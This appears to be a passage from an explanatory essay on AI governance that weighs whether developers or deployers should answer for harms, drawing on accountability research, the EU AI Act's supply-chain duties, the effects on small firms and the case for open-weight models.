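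The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned in 2024 that people may get weaker protection in third-party products than in the developer's own chatbot, even when both run on the same model. A third party may write a careless system prompt or leave out the filters. This is a reason to give deployers duties of their own, but the developer can also help by supplying filters that are on by default and cutting off customers who misuse the model.

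### Responsibility along the supply chain

Both sides assume that someone can see what is happening. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh questioned this in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), describing an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company can't see who supplies its suppliers or what its customers' customers do. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023) and found that dividing software into modules let engineers treat many ethical questions as the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

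The Act is meant to make companies pass information along the supply chain. When a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, it becomes the new provider, and the original provider has to hand over documents, describe known failures and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may use its system that way. Such a statement is easy to make, so cautious suppliers will probably include one routinely. An image-editing app usually isn't high-risk, so its maker gets only basic information about the model, and possibly nothing if the model is open-source.

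### Small firms and concentrated power

Small firms could suffer whether deployers or developers are held responsible for harm. If deployers are responsible, a large developer can use its contracts to push the cost onto customers who cannot inspect the model. Making developers responsible favors the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and testers, while a small rival may have to give up. The Act's exemptions for open-source models and its lower fines for small firms reduce that burden, but they also weaken the duties on some of the products that people abuse most easily.

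Making developers responsible for everything would also give them more power. A handful of companies would decide what thousands of products may discuss or depict, and would have a legal reason to monitor their customers. Payment companies' dealings with Civitai show that a business under pressure can impose a rule much broader than the problem. A deployer that disagrees with a developer's rules can use an open-weight model instead if it can run its own safeguards, which is a good reason not to regulate these models out of existence.
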